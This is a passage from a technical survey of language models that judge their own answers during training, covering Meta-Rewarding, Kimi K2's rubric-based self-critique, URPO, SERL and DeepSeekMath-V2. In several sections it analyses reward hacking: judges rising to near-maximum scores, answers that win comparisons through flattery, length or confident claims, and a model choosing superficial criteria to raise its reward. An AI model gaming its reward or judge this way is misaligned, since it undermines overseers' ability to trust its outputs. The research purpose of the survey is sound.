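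The evidence that the judge improved is weaker still. Its agreement with people rose to 66.6% after round 2, then fell back to about where it started. The researchers suspect that the judge had adapted to model-written answers, which differ from the human-written answers in the test. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same explanation. The final judge agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of 170 pairs of model-written answers, compared with 53.0% for the simpler loop and 56.0% for the original Llama model.

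The meta-judge also developed a bias toward higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these choices taught the judge to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The meta-judge's preference for whichever judgment came first grew as well. The group trained the judge only in the first two rounds and used only pairs of answers in rounds 3 and 4. The meta-judge had no outside check either, so adding it had only moved the problem up a level.

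### Why the loops stall

Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off in realistic settings, and Wu and colleagues found that scores near the maximum made further progress hard to detect. Later work has traced these limits to several causes, which can occur together.

One problem with self-rewarding training is that the preferred and rejected answers become too similar. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran the original loop on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the training pairs. Over four rounds, the score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too, and reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied.

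This matters because of the way DPO changes the weights. For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

−β × (1 − σ(r)) × [ ∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l) ]

where w and l are again the preferred and rejected answers, and r is β times the amount by which training has widened the gap between their log-probabilities. Each ∇ term is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that answer more likely. At the start of a round r is 0, so the middle factor is 0.5 for every pair, and the strength of the update depends on the bracket. If the two answers are near-paraphrases, the directions are almost the same and nearly cancel. The researchers prove that the bracket can be no larger than a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the answers.

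Their remedy takes the two answers in each pair from different stages of training. The current model and the original model each write seven answers, the current model scores all 14, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected answer. This stops the bad examples from improving along with the model. The researchers then train a temporary model on the pairs and have it write seven more answers. If the best of these scores higher than the current preferred answer, it replaces that answer. Finally, they go back to the current model and train it on the improved pairs.

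Each round of the new method includes two training runs, so the researchers compared two rounds of it with four of the old method. The new method's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.4%, against 19.7% for the old one. Using old rejected answers without the temporary model gave 29.1% after four rounds, so most of the benefit came from keeping the rejected answers poor. With Llama 3.1 70B, the new method's win rate was only slightly higher, at 33.7% against 32.9%, which suggests that the problem may be less severe in larger models.

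The old loop slowed in the paper's results, although the paper describes it as collapsing. Its win rate still rose in the fourth round, from 17.1% to 19.7%, but its Arena-Hard score slipped from 9.4% to 8.8%. The quality of the judge also mattered. Replacing the self-judge with AutoJ-13B, a separate model trained to judge, raised the old loop's final win rate to 28.9%. The length-corrected win rate did not improve, but the Arena-Hard score rose to 13.8%, so longer answers probably don't explain all of the improvement.

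A coarse scale makes similar answers even harder to separate. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), two of the judges tested gave even rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. More capable judges have the same problem. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100, but the model used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. Direct comparison can recover much of the lost information. When GPT-5 compared two tied answers, it picked the better one 78.5% of the time.

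The loop can also go wrong by treating a doubtful verdict as certain. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) attributes the fading gains in models of around 7 billion parameters to this overconfidence, which builds up from round to round. Its method ranks the same answers with the current model and the previous round's model, then measures how consistent the rankings are. If the consistency C is 0.8, training gives a weight of 0.8 to the chosen label and 0.2 to its reverse. If C is 0.5, training pushes the model towards having no preference. The method ranks answers by probability because the researchers considered small models too weak to judge in writing, but the same check would work with written verdicts.

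Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found a more basic inconsistency between two ways a DPO-trained model can judge responses, its written verdicts and the reward implied by DPO's formula. In a self-rewarding loop with Mistral 7B, the two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance, and nearly as often on pairs the model had just trained on. Since the implied reward usually agrees with the training labels, the new model's written verdicts probably contradicted about half of the verdicts its predecessor had supplied as labels.

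The researchers penalized disagreement between the two judges and ran DPO only on pairs where both judges agreed. They report a 14% improvement in the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Requiring agreement filters out noise, but not mistakes that both judges share.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of why repeated rounds help. It studies a simplified loop in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The analysis depends on κ, the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely answer to a prompt. κ is 10 if p is always 0.1, and 2 if p is always 0.5. When κ is large compared with the number of training samples, a single round can fail regardless of the algorithm. Over many rounds, the effect of a poor start shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls roughly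 as the inverse square root of the number of samples.

But the target in this proof is the model's own preferred answer, which may be wrong. The theory explains how a loop can make a model more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. The same danger exists when the judge writes verdicts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model's approval of its own answers rose sharply while their accuracy stayed flat. Concentrating on a preferred answer also leaves less variety for the model to learn from in the next round. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues more generally that once a self-training model has learned what it can from its own data, more training amounts to copying itself.

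Training can still fail with a perfect judge. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) notes that iterative DPO can become unstable when developers repeatedly replace the reference model, the starting point from which DPO measures change, and proposes merging models as a remedy. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems with REINFORCE instead of DPO. Its rate of correct first attempts rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. The reward was verifiable, as *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out in a survey of such loops, so errors by a judge cannot explain the collapse. Penalties for moving too far from earlier weights did not prevent it.

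## Kimi K2: scoring its own answers against written rubrics

Nine months before DeepSeek-V4, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, trained Kimi K2 partly on the model's own judgments. K2 has just over a trillion parameters. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) calls the method a self-critique rubric reward. The model compares its own answers in pairs, guided by written rubrics. Moonshot uses tasks with checkable answers to keep correcting the model's judgment, an outside check that Meta-Rewarding lacked.

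K2 was one of several judges in its own training. Moonshot used K2's scores for work that no rule can grade, such as creative writing and open-ended questions. It graded mathematics with answer keys and code with unit tests. Programs checked whether answers followed instructions about length or style, and a language model judged whether they followed subtler instructions. An extra check flagged answers that falsely claimed to have followed the instructions. A separately trained judge looked for factual claims that the material in the prompt did not support.

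### From preference data to a ranking

K2 first learned to judge during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates good examples. Moonshot assembled a mix of public and in-house preference datasets for it to learn from. Moonshot doesn't say how large they were, so readers can't compare K2's need for human labels with the 1,630 judging examples in the first self-rewarding loop.

During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to a prompt. In the role of critic, it then compares them in pairs against the rubrics, and the results put the answers in order. Moonshot doesn't explain whether the critic writes out its reasons before choosing, or how it converts the order into rewards. Training minimizes the following loss, averaged over the answers in the group:

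loss = ( r − r̄ − τ × log( π(y)/π_old(y) ) )²

Here r is the reward for answer y, r̄ is the group's average reward, π(y) is the policy's current probability of y, and π_old(y) is its probability when the policy wrote the answer. A larger τ makes the update smaller. The loss for an answer is zero when the logarithm of π(y)/π_old(y) equals (r − r̄)/τ. If an answer scored 0.5 above the average, training would pull its probability towards 1.65 times the old value with τ at 1, and towards 1.28 times with τ at 2.

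Unlike GRPO, this formula doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so a narrow win can count for less than a clear one. But this requires rewards that reflect the size of the win, and a ranking gives only the order of the answers.

Two other settings are relevant to problems that slowed the earlier loops. Moonshot set a token budget for each type of task and penalized answers that exceeded it, which limits how much the policy can gain from a judge that favors longer answers. For creative writing and complex reasoning, Moonshot also sampled K2's answers with more randomness early in training and less later. This was meant to encourage exploration, but it should also have given the critic more varied answers to compare.

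### What the rubrics ask for

Moonshot's core rubrics describe the values it wants the assistant to have. Its prescriptive rubrics are bans, meant to eliminate reward hacking.

| Rubric | Type | What it asks of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and relevance | Core | Meet the whole request briefly, avoid needless detail and long lists, and give one definite answer when the user expects a choice |
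| Conversational fluency and engagement | Core | Keep the conversation natural, with relevant observations, a fitting tone and a follow-up question where it helps |
| Objective and grounded interaction | Core | Stick to the substance, without flattery or remarks about how unusual the request is |
| Initial praise | Prescriptive | Don't open by complimenting the user or the question |
| Explicit justification | Prescriptive | Don't explain why the answer is good or how well it fulfilled the request |

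Both bans target easy ways to win a comparison. A closing line such as "this plan covers everything you asked for" doesn't help the user, but a judge may treat it as evidence that the plan is complete. Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction, but the company left those rubrics out of its list.

K2 may weigh a rubric against its "internal priors", presumably its preferences from earlier training, unless Moonshot makes the rubric mandatory. Moonshot presents this as an advantage because the critic can adapt as the policy's answers change. But the written rubrics then don't fully determine the reward, and a preference for K2's own style could still decide a close comparison.

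### Correcting the critic with checkable tasks

While the policy trains, Moonshot keeps updating the critic with the policy's latest answers to verifiable prompts. It doesn't specify how a correct or incorrect answer becomes a training signal for the critic, but one simple method would be to compare right answers with wrong ones. Suppose K2 writes eight solutions to a math problem, and the answer key shows that three are right. Pairing each right solution with each wrong one gives 15 comparisons with a known winner, without anyone having to label them. Training would then reward the critic for picking the winner in each pair.

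Moonshot calls this transfer learning. It expects that a critic whose judgments of checkable work are constantly corrected will also get better at judging work that can't be checked. It hopes to improve qualities including helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning, factuality and safety. This is more plausible for some of these qualities than for others. Finding a false step in a proof probably takes some of the same skill as finding one in an argument about tax policy. But an answer key doesn't show whether a story is dull, so if the critic starts to favor one kind of story, training on checkable tasks is unlikely to correct this.

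Skill at mathematics didn't make DeepSeek-R1 a good general judge, but K2's critic also gets direct practice at judging.

It is also unclear whether the policy and the critic share weights. Moonshot states that the model judges its own outputs, which suggests a single network. But it also describes refining "the critic model" in step with the policy, and that could be a second network, copied from K2 and updated separately.

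*Kimi K2* does not isolate the effect of the self-critique reward or of the critic's updates with an ablation, a test that removes one component and measures what changes. The paper therefore doesn't show how much either contributes, although Moonshot did run an ablation for part of its optimizer, training two small models with and without it.

The finished model did well on open-ended tasks. In July 2025 it ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, K2's win rate was 85.0%, against 72.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the next best of the models tested. On the hard prompts, K2's win rate was 54.5%, behind Claude Opus 4 at 59.7%.

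K2's largest lead was in writing, where the self-critique reward applied. This is encouraging, but K2's initial training and fine-tuning examples could also explain the lead. The Arena-Hard judge was also a language model, and it may have shared some of the critic's preferences.

### Why the answers can sound too confident

Moonshot warns that its rubrics may favor confident answers even when a question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion. One cause is the clarity rubric, which rewards a single, definite answer when a user asks for a recommendation. The other is a rule against disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". Moonshot acknowledges that such phrases can reflect appropriate humility, but its framework often penalizes them as uninformative or performative.

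The company attributes the rule on hedging to the prescriptive rubrics, but neither of the two rubrics it lists mentions hedging. Either the list is incomplete or the critic applies the ban on self-justification to any remark in an answer about the answer itself.

Suppose a user asks whether to refinance a mortgage but doesn't say how long they will keep the house. One answer explains that refinancing only pays off after several years, says it's unclear whether the user will stay that long, and asks. The other tells the user to refinance now and save money every month. The first is better advice, but the second scores higher on the rubrics because it is shorter, picks a side and doesn't hedge. If the critic makes the same choice across thousands of prompts, the policy will learn to sound certain when it shouldn't.

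Overstating certainty differs from ordinary reward hacking because the policy would be following the rubrics. Updates from checkable tasks do little to prevent it, since a correct solution matches the answer key whether or not it expresses doubt. High win rates don't show that the problem is rare either, because human voters and model judges may also favor confident answers. Moonshot doesn't measure how often K2 overstates its certainty, but suggests that future rubrics could treat well-calibrated uncertainty in finer detail.

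### Longer rulesets and more lenient judges

The natural fix is to add another rule, such as one that permits hedging when the request leaves out something important. Rubrics tend to grow this way, with a new rule for each newly discovered fault. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that this growth has a downside.

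Judge models were shown an exchange between a user and an AI and asked whether the AI had broken a rule. In one condition they saw the rules one at a time, and in the other they saw all 57 together. The rules came from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. If a judge finds a violation of a rule shown alone, it should also find at least one violation in a set that contains that rule.

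The judges sometimes scored a rule differently when they saw it alone than when they saw it as part of a larger set, which the researchers call multi-rule inconsistency. When this happened, the judge was almost always more lenient with the larger set. For every model tested, the inconsistency increased with the number of rules.

In one case, an AI told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, flagged a violation when it was given only the rule against regulated advice, but found no major violations when it was given all 57 rules. In another case, a user asked whether their family would be better off if the user died, and the AI answered yes. Olmo-3-32B, an open model, flagged this answer when it was given only the rule against encouraging self-harm. When it was given all the rules, it cited the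 same one but rated the answer as probably acceptable because the AI was "being cautious".

The Olmo case shows that a judge can recall the relevant rule and still apply it badly. That may be why prompting the judges to use structured reasoning didn't reliably make them more consistent. Training the judge further did help, as did rewriting the rules more clearly. Liao and colleagues suspect that current training contributes to the problem, because developers typically reward models for following rules one at a time rather than as a set.

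Inconsistency alone isn't enough to tell which verdict is wrong. In a third case, a user who felt "a bit buzzed" asked whether to take the wheel from a drunker driver, and the AI urged them to do it. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, classified this as possible encouragement of illegal behavior when given only that rule, but as safe when given all the rules. The second verdict isn't absurd, though neither person should have been driving. The instability is a problem for a reward whichever verdict is right, because adding an unrelated rule can change what the policy learns about an old one.

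K2 is probably less exposed than these judges were, because its published list has five rubrics and its critic chooses between two answers instead of searching one for violations. If both answers open with flattery and the critic misses it, it may still pick the better one. But if only one does, the flattering answer might beat the plain one, and training would reinforce the habit that Moonshot wrote the rule to remove.

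Checking each rule separately would avoid the effect of a long list, but it would take many more comparisons. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so five rubrics would require 140 comparisons and 57 rules would require 1,596. Developers can also keep each list short by writing a separate rubric for each prompt, as DeepSeek did for V3.2 and may have done for the rubric-guided data in V4.

### Later Kimi models

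Moonshot extended the method in its next major model. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes generative reward models for coding agents, search agents and agents that produce things such as documents or web pages, as well as for chat. These models supplement verifiable rewards. For instance, a test might check that a web page loads, while the reward model rates how it looks. The qualities they assess include helpfulness, an appropriate level of detail, visual appeal and strict adherence to instructions.

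K2.5's training also used several alternative rubrics, each suited to a type of task, to reduce reward hacking and keep the policy from overfitting to a single standard. This is consistent with the findings on long rulesets, provided that each rubric is short. The bias towards confidence could remain, though, because the alternatives might all reward decisive answers.

Moonshot presents K2.5's judges as a continuation of K2's self-critique, but in describing the reward it doesn't say which model did the judging. For one kind of task, synthetic visual puzzles, it names the older Kimi K2 as the verifier, so at least part of K2.5's feedback came from a model other than the one in training.

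There is less evidence about later versions. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort, but not the reward. According to the commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of effort, then distilled them into one model. If K3 still used self-judging, it was probably in training the teachers for general tasks, much as in DeepSeek-V4's specialists.

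Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes the announcement as a launch post, not a technical report, and says the model received substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of task types. More training makes the quality of the reward more important, but this doesn't show whether K3 or K3.1 Pro still acts as its own critic.

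## URPO and SERL: training one model to answer and to judge

DeepSeek and Moonshot describe models that judge their own answers, but neither company's report compares such a model with one that learns from a separate judge. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Moore Threads AI, made that comparison in *URPO*, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They objected to the usual separate judge because maintaining several models and training stages is cumbersome, a frozen judge does not improve with the policy, and preference data trains only the judge, although the policy might learn from it too. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also trained one model to both answer and judge, but without preference labels. Both papers were presented at AAAI 2026.

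### Three kinds of prompt in one training run

URPO mixes three kinds of prompt and uses GRPO to update the same weights on all of them.

| Prompt | What the model writes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A math or coding problem | Solutions | A rule checks each one |
| A question with answers that are already ranked | A score for each answer | Agreement with the known ranking |
| An open-ended request | Eight answers, then a score for each | The model's own scores |

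For the second kind, the prompt contains the question and all the answers, and the model lists its scores in order. The reward is Kendall's τ, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Suppose the labels rank four answers A, B, C, D, and the model scores them 9, 2, 8 and 1. Five of the six pairs are in the right order and one, B and C, is reversed, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. DeepSeek-GRM's rule would have given these scores the full reward because A scored highest. When the data contains only one preferred and one rejected answer, τ is +1 or −1, or 0 for a tie.

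On open-ended prompts, the model reads its eight answers together and writes eight scores, which GRPO uses directly as rewards. This takes far less computation than comparing the answers in pairs. Nothing rewards or corrects the scoring on these prompts, so the model learns to judge only from the ranked answers.

Kendall's τ also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, but GRPO's advantages depend on it. If the true order is A, B, C, D, the judge gets the same reward for scores of 9, 8, 2 and 1 as for 9, 4, 3 and 1. When the model scores its own answers, the first set of scores gives the second-best answer an advantage of +0.85 and the second set gives it −0.08. The model learns from the labels which answers are better but not by how much, and the size of the gaps can affect whether training reinforces a middling answer.

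For the first 100 steps, the researchers left out the open-ended requests, so the model practiced judging before its own scores counted. They also removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, to allow more exploration. That penalty helps prevent reward hacking, so without it URPO depends heavily on its labels to keep the model's judgments accurate.

The training data included about 105,000 math problems, 14,000 coding problems and 180,000 open-ended prompts. The preference labels came from five public datasets, but Lu and colleagues don't say how many labels there were in total. They trained the separate reward models in their comparison on the same datasets, so URPO removes the need for a separate reward model but still needs preference labels. They say the rankings came from human or AI preferences, so other models may have supplied some of the labels.

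### One model against a separate judge

The main comparison starts from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The baseline runs used GRPO to train the policy on the problems and the open-ended requests, with a separate reward model scoring the answers to the requests. One reward model was scalar, and the other was generative and used the same scoring format as URPO. In the table, AIME is the average score for the 2024 and 2025 competitions, and RewardBench measures the judge's accuracy.

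| | AlpacaEval 2 | AIME | Average of math tests | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.61 | 2.08 | 24.73 | 57.22 |
| GRPO, separate scalar reward model | 36.40 | 9.59 | 32.08 | 79.68 |
| GRPO, separate generative reward model | 42.24 | 12.08 | 32.66 | 83.55 |
| URPO | 44.84 | 16.46 | 35.66 | 85.15 |

URPO leads in every column, but on AlpacaEval it beat the separate generative judge by 2.6 points and the untrained model by only 3.2. An earlier version of the paper, *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives 43.11 for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which is also close to URPO's score. Neither version gives a margin of error.

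The AIME gain is 36% in relative terms, from 58 to 79 correct attempts out of 480 (60 problems with eight attempts each). Every run used a rule to reward the math answers, so URPO's self-scoring can't have produced this gain directly. Lu and colleagues think that practice in judging improved the model's reasoning. To separate the effect of this practice from that of self-scoring, they would have needed a run in which the policy practiced judging but a separate model scored its open-ended answers.

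The AIME gain also did not appear on Qwen3-8B, a newer model, where URPO scored 21.25 and the policy trained with a separate generative judge scored 22.50. Their math averages were nearly equal. URPO's advantage on AlpacaEval was more robust. It led by 39.25 to 36.77 on Qwen3-8B and by 41.49 to 36.15 on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on reasoning. The researchers had to use that version because reinforcement learning on the ordinary Llama model collapsed. They concluded that a base model needs some competence before this kind of training can work.

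### What each kind of data contributes

Lu and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5-7B experiment with each kind of data removed.

| Data left out | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of math tests | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.84 | 35.66 | Not reported |
| Open-ended requests | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| Math and coding problems | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| Preference labels | Not reported | Not reported | 62.39 |

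The RewardBench score of 85.15 therefore comes from a run without open-ended requests, in which the model never scored its own answers. It shows that a model can become a slightly better judge by also learning to solve problems, but not that grading its own answers has the same effect. The paper reports no RewardBench score for the run that did best on AlpacaEval.

The researchers attribute the judge's improvement to the problems, since the separate generative reward model was trained on preference labels alone and reached 83.55. But the run that used open-ended requests instead of problems reached 84.70, so most of the benefit may come from mixing in almost any other kind of task. Doubling the share of preference data in the run without open-ended requests added only 0.16 points.

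The best evidence that self-scoring works is in the AlpacaEval column. Training without open-ended requests lowered the model's score by 10 points, while training with them raised it above its starting point. The model evidently learned something about answering ordinary requests from its own scores.

When trained without preference labels, the judge was hardly better than the untrained model. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model can't become a reliable judge from rewards it generates itself without human preference data first. It would have been useful to know how good that run's answers were, because it is the closest URPO comes to self-judging without an anchor.

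A high RewardBench score shows only static accuracy, which is agreement with labels on a fixed set of answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that the judge with the highest static accuracy isn't always the best source of rewards. One of its comparisons used two judges with 4 billion parameters each, both of which reasoned before scoring. The policy that learned from the specially trained judge peaked at a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the policy that learned from the off-the-shelf judge.

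*SPARK* (2025) trains a model to judge by using its own checked solutions to math problems instead of preference labels. It turns these solutions into exercises, such as deciding whether a solution is right or which of two is better. The model also practices correcting its wrong answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO training on answering alone raised the math average from 51.2 to 51.8, on judging alone to 51.6, and on both to 53.2. The full method, which makes new exercises from the model's latest answers, reached 56.6.

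SPARK's judging exercises all came from mathematics, yet its accuracy on RewardBench 2, which covers many subjects, rose from 49.5 to 58.8. This supports Moonshot's hope that practice on checkable work improves a critic's judgment elsewhere. But all the rewards for SPARK's answers came from rules, so the experiment tests joint training, not self-judging.

### SERL: a ranking made from the model's own votes

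Ou and colleagues at Zhejiang University and Alibaba built SERL (Self-Examining Reinforcement Learning) for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing summaries and stories. For each prompt, the model writes four answers. It then compares each of the six possible pairs four times, making 24 judgments in total. On most tasks, it explains its reasoning before it picks a winner. The two answers swap places in half of the judgments to counter position bias.

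In SERL, an answer's reward is the number of judgments it wins divided by 24. The method adapts Copeland scoring, a voting rule from 1951 that scores each candidate by the results of its head-to-head contests. SERL counts every judgment separately, so beating another answer 4–0 earns more than beating it 3–1.

Suppose the answers are equally long and the model consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to D, except in one judgment, where it picks B over A.

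| Answer | Judgments won | Reward | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0.46 | +1.16 |
| B | 9 | 0.38 | +0.70 |
| C | 4 | 0.17 | −0.46 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | −1.39 |

The same 24 judgments also train the judge. Each earns +1 if its winner has a higher reward than its loser, −1 if lower, and 0 if they are tied. Here 23 judgments earn +1, and the one that picked B over A earns −1. GRPO turns these rewards into an advantage of +0.21 for each of the 23 and −4.80 for the other. Training therefore strongly discourages the reasoning that led to that judgment.

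SERL also adjusts for length. It counts a comparison only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's, and it gives more credit to shorter winners. A 100-word answer that beats a 110-word one earns 1.1 wins, but a 110-word answer that beats a 100-word one earns only 0.91. Without this control, the average summary grew from about 600 tokens to more than 1,000 in a few dozen steps.

### How well SERL worked

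The starting model was Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. The extended paper, *SERL* (2025), reports training it on 3,000 news articles to summarize, 3,000 story prompts and 5,000 general prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. The researchers discarded UltraFeedback's labels and the human-written summaries and stories.

SERL raised Qwen3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 52.37% to 59.90%, close to the 62.16% of Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large. For summaries and stories, GPT-4o compared the trained model's work with the original's on 300 test prompts, in both orders, and a model won only if GPT-4o preferred its work both times. The trained model's summaries won 120 times, tied 137 and lost 43. Its stories won 78 times, tied 213 and lost 9. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gained 2.8 points on AlpacaEval.

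SERL also beat Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding on all three tasks. The researchers had removed the human-derived training examples from both methods to put them on equal terms with SERL. This did not test either method at its best, because the first self-rewarding team had found that its loop worked far worse without examples of judging. In story writing, SERL did about as well as Online-DPO, winning 31 comparisons and losing 28. Online-DPO is a simpler method in which the model picks the better of two answers and gets no training as a judge.

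Ou and colleagues also trained a baseline model to write summaries, using a rule that rewards overlap with the words of a human-written summary. SERL's summaries beat the baseline's 295 times out of 300, with 5 ties. This result shows why they wanted a judge, since word overlap is objective but can fail to measure how good a summary is.

The researchers tested what training the judge added by removing its reward and keeping the reward for answers. The length-corrected win rate then reached only 54.50%, so training the judge accounts for 5.4 of the 7.5 points gained with both rewards. It accounts for 4.4 of the 14.8 points gained on the uncorrected win rate, which rose from 55.07% to 69.88%. Training only the judge left the quality of the model's answers about the same.

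### Why a judge can be consistent and wrong

Both methods do without a separate reward model, but they correct their judges in very different ways.

| | URPO | SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Outside labels used in training | Preference rankings and answers to checkable problems | None |
| What a good judgment must match | The labeled ranking | The ranking from the model's own votes |
| Judging per open-ended prompt | One reading of eight answers | 24 comparisons of four answers |
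| Test of the judge against outside labels | RewardBench | None reported |

In the SERL example, suppose that B is the better answer because A contains a subtle mistake, and that the model noticed the mistake in only one of its four comparisons. Training then makes that correct judgment less likely. If A and B had come from URPO's labeled data, URPO would have rewarded the correct judgment for matching the label, no matter how rarely the model made it.

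A judge that is wrong every time is even harder to correct. If the model always prefers the answer with the most bullet points, all 24 judgments fit the ranking and earn +1. Because these rewards are equal, the judge receives no training signal. Meanwhile, the rewards for answers train the policy to write more bullet points.

Consistency is still useful if a model is right more often than wrong, because its majority verdict is then more reliable than a single judgment, and training it to agree with the majority removes noise. Repeated voting helped DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-GRM for the same reason. Consistency training can make better use of the judgment a model already has, and Qwen3-8B had plenty from its earlier training. People also wrote SERL's judging prompts, which include criteria such as factuality and conciseness for summaries. SERL therefore avoids outside labels only in its own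 stage of training.

The judge's average reward rose from 0.45 to 0.6 during training, which Ou and colleagues interpret as 80% accuracy in matching the overall ranking. Each judgment helps create the ranking it has to match, so a judge that tossed a coin for all 24 comparisons would still average a reward of about 0.29, ignoring the length adjustment. A judge that reliably chose the worse answer would earn the maximum reward of 1.

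*Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of a related reward. The researchers trained one model to write research reports and to choose the criteria for judging them. The model's reward for choosing criteria rose when several reports written under the same criteria reached similar conclusions. When the researchers stopped training the report writer, the model learned to choose superficial criteria that led to near-identical reports and discouraged citations, and the share of valid citations fell sharply. Zhu and colleagues treat consistency as a sign of stability, not correctness. In the full method, GPT-5.2 regularly adjusts which criteria are allowed.

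A judge's verdicts can be checked against a right answer without human labels. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) does this with a method called SpyRL. Five players write a summary or story from the same source, but one of them, the "spy", gets a copy with 20% of the text hidden. The players then vote on who the spy is. A correct vote earns a reward, and writers lose reward when they attract suspicion. A consistent but mistaken judge would do badly because the program checks votes against the spy's actual identity.

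In 100 games on each task, GPT-4o gave lower rankings to the outputs that drew more votes. But spotting missing information is only part of judging quality. A writer with the full text can still produce a dull story, and the game provides no way to check whether the players are right to dislike it.

### From 8 billion parameters to a trillion

URPO's results support DeepSeek's claim that joint training helps, but at a much smaller scale. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. A larger model might judge better from the start and need fewer labels, but it might also gain less from joint training. In SPARK's experiments on models that read images, judging scores rose by 12.1 points at 7 billion parameters and by 3.0 at 32 billion. The gains in mathematics shrank less, from 9.7 to 7.8 points.

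SERL's published curves cover only 48 training steps, and results from the self-rewarding loops show that a judge can improve early and then drift. A longer run also gives the policy far more opportunity to find answers that its judge scores too highly. *SERL* does not compare its method with a separate reward model, so only URPO's experiments provide direct evidence on whether one network is better than two.

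Most of the evidence on open-ended answers also comes from other language models. GPT-4o judged URPO's AlpacaEval answers and SERL's summaries and stories, while GPT-4 judged SERL's AlpacaEval answers. Ou and colleagues checked some of GPT-4o's judgments of summaries against GPT-4 Turbo's and found similar results. This is another test of consistency, and the two models come from the same company and may favor the same kinds of answers.

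Training and testing overlapped even more for general questions, because SERL's judge was trained with a prompt that follows the one AlpacaEval uses to grade answers. The model was therefore trained to satisfy almost the same instructions that later determined its score. Neither paper reports whether people preferred the new answers.

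## DeepSeekMath-V2: rewarding a model for grading its own proofs accurately

Mathematical proofs test a judge more strictly than summaries and stories do, because experts can establish whether a proof is sound. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek model that writes proofs in ordinary language and then grades them. Part of its reward depends on how accurate the grade is, so the model can't raise its reward just by praising its own work. DeepSeek published the paper in November 2025, five months before V4.

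Developers had mostly taught models mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, which took scores on competitions such as AIME close to the maximum within a year. But a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, and rewarding that answer would reinforce an invalid method. Many problems also ask for a proof and have no final answer to check.

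Models trained on final answers were also bad at judging proofs. They accepted a large share of wrong proofs, including some with obvious flaws. When the researchers asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find faults. The model could fix faults that the verifier pointed out, but it didn't check its own work as strictly as the verifier did.

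### Training a verifier, and checking its complaints

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them several times, because its first attempts were short and full of errors. Mathematicians then graded a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0.

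The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists any faults and gives a grade. The researchers trained it with GRPO, using this reward:

reward = F × (1 − |verifier's grade − expert's grade|)

F is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. A verifier that scores a proof 1 when the expert scored it 0.5 earns a reward of 0.5.

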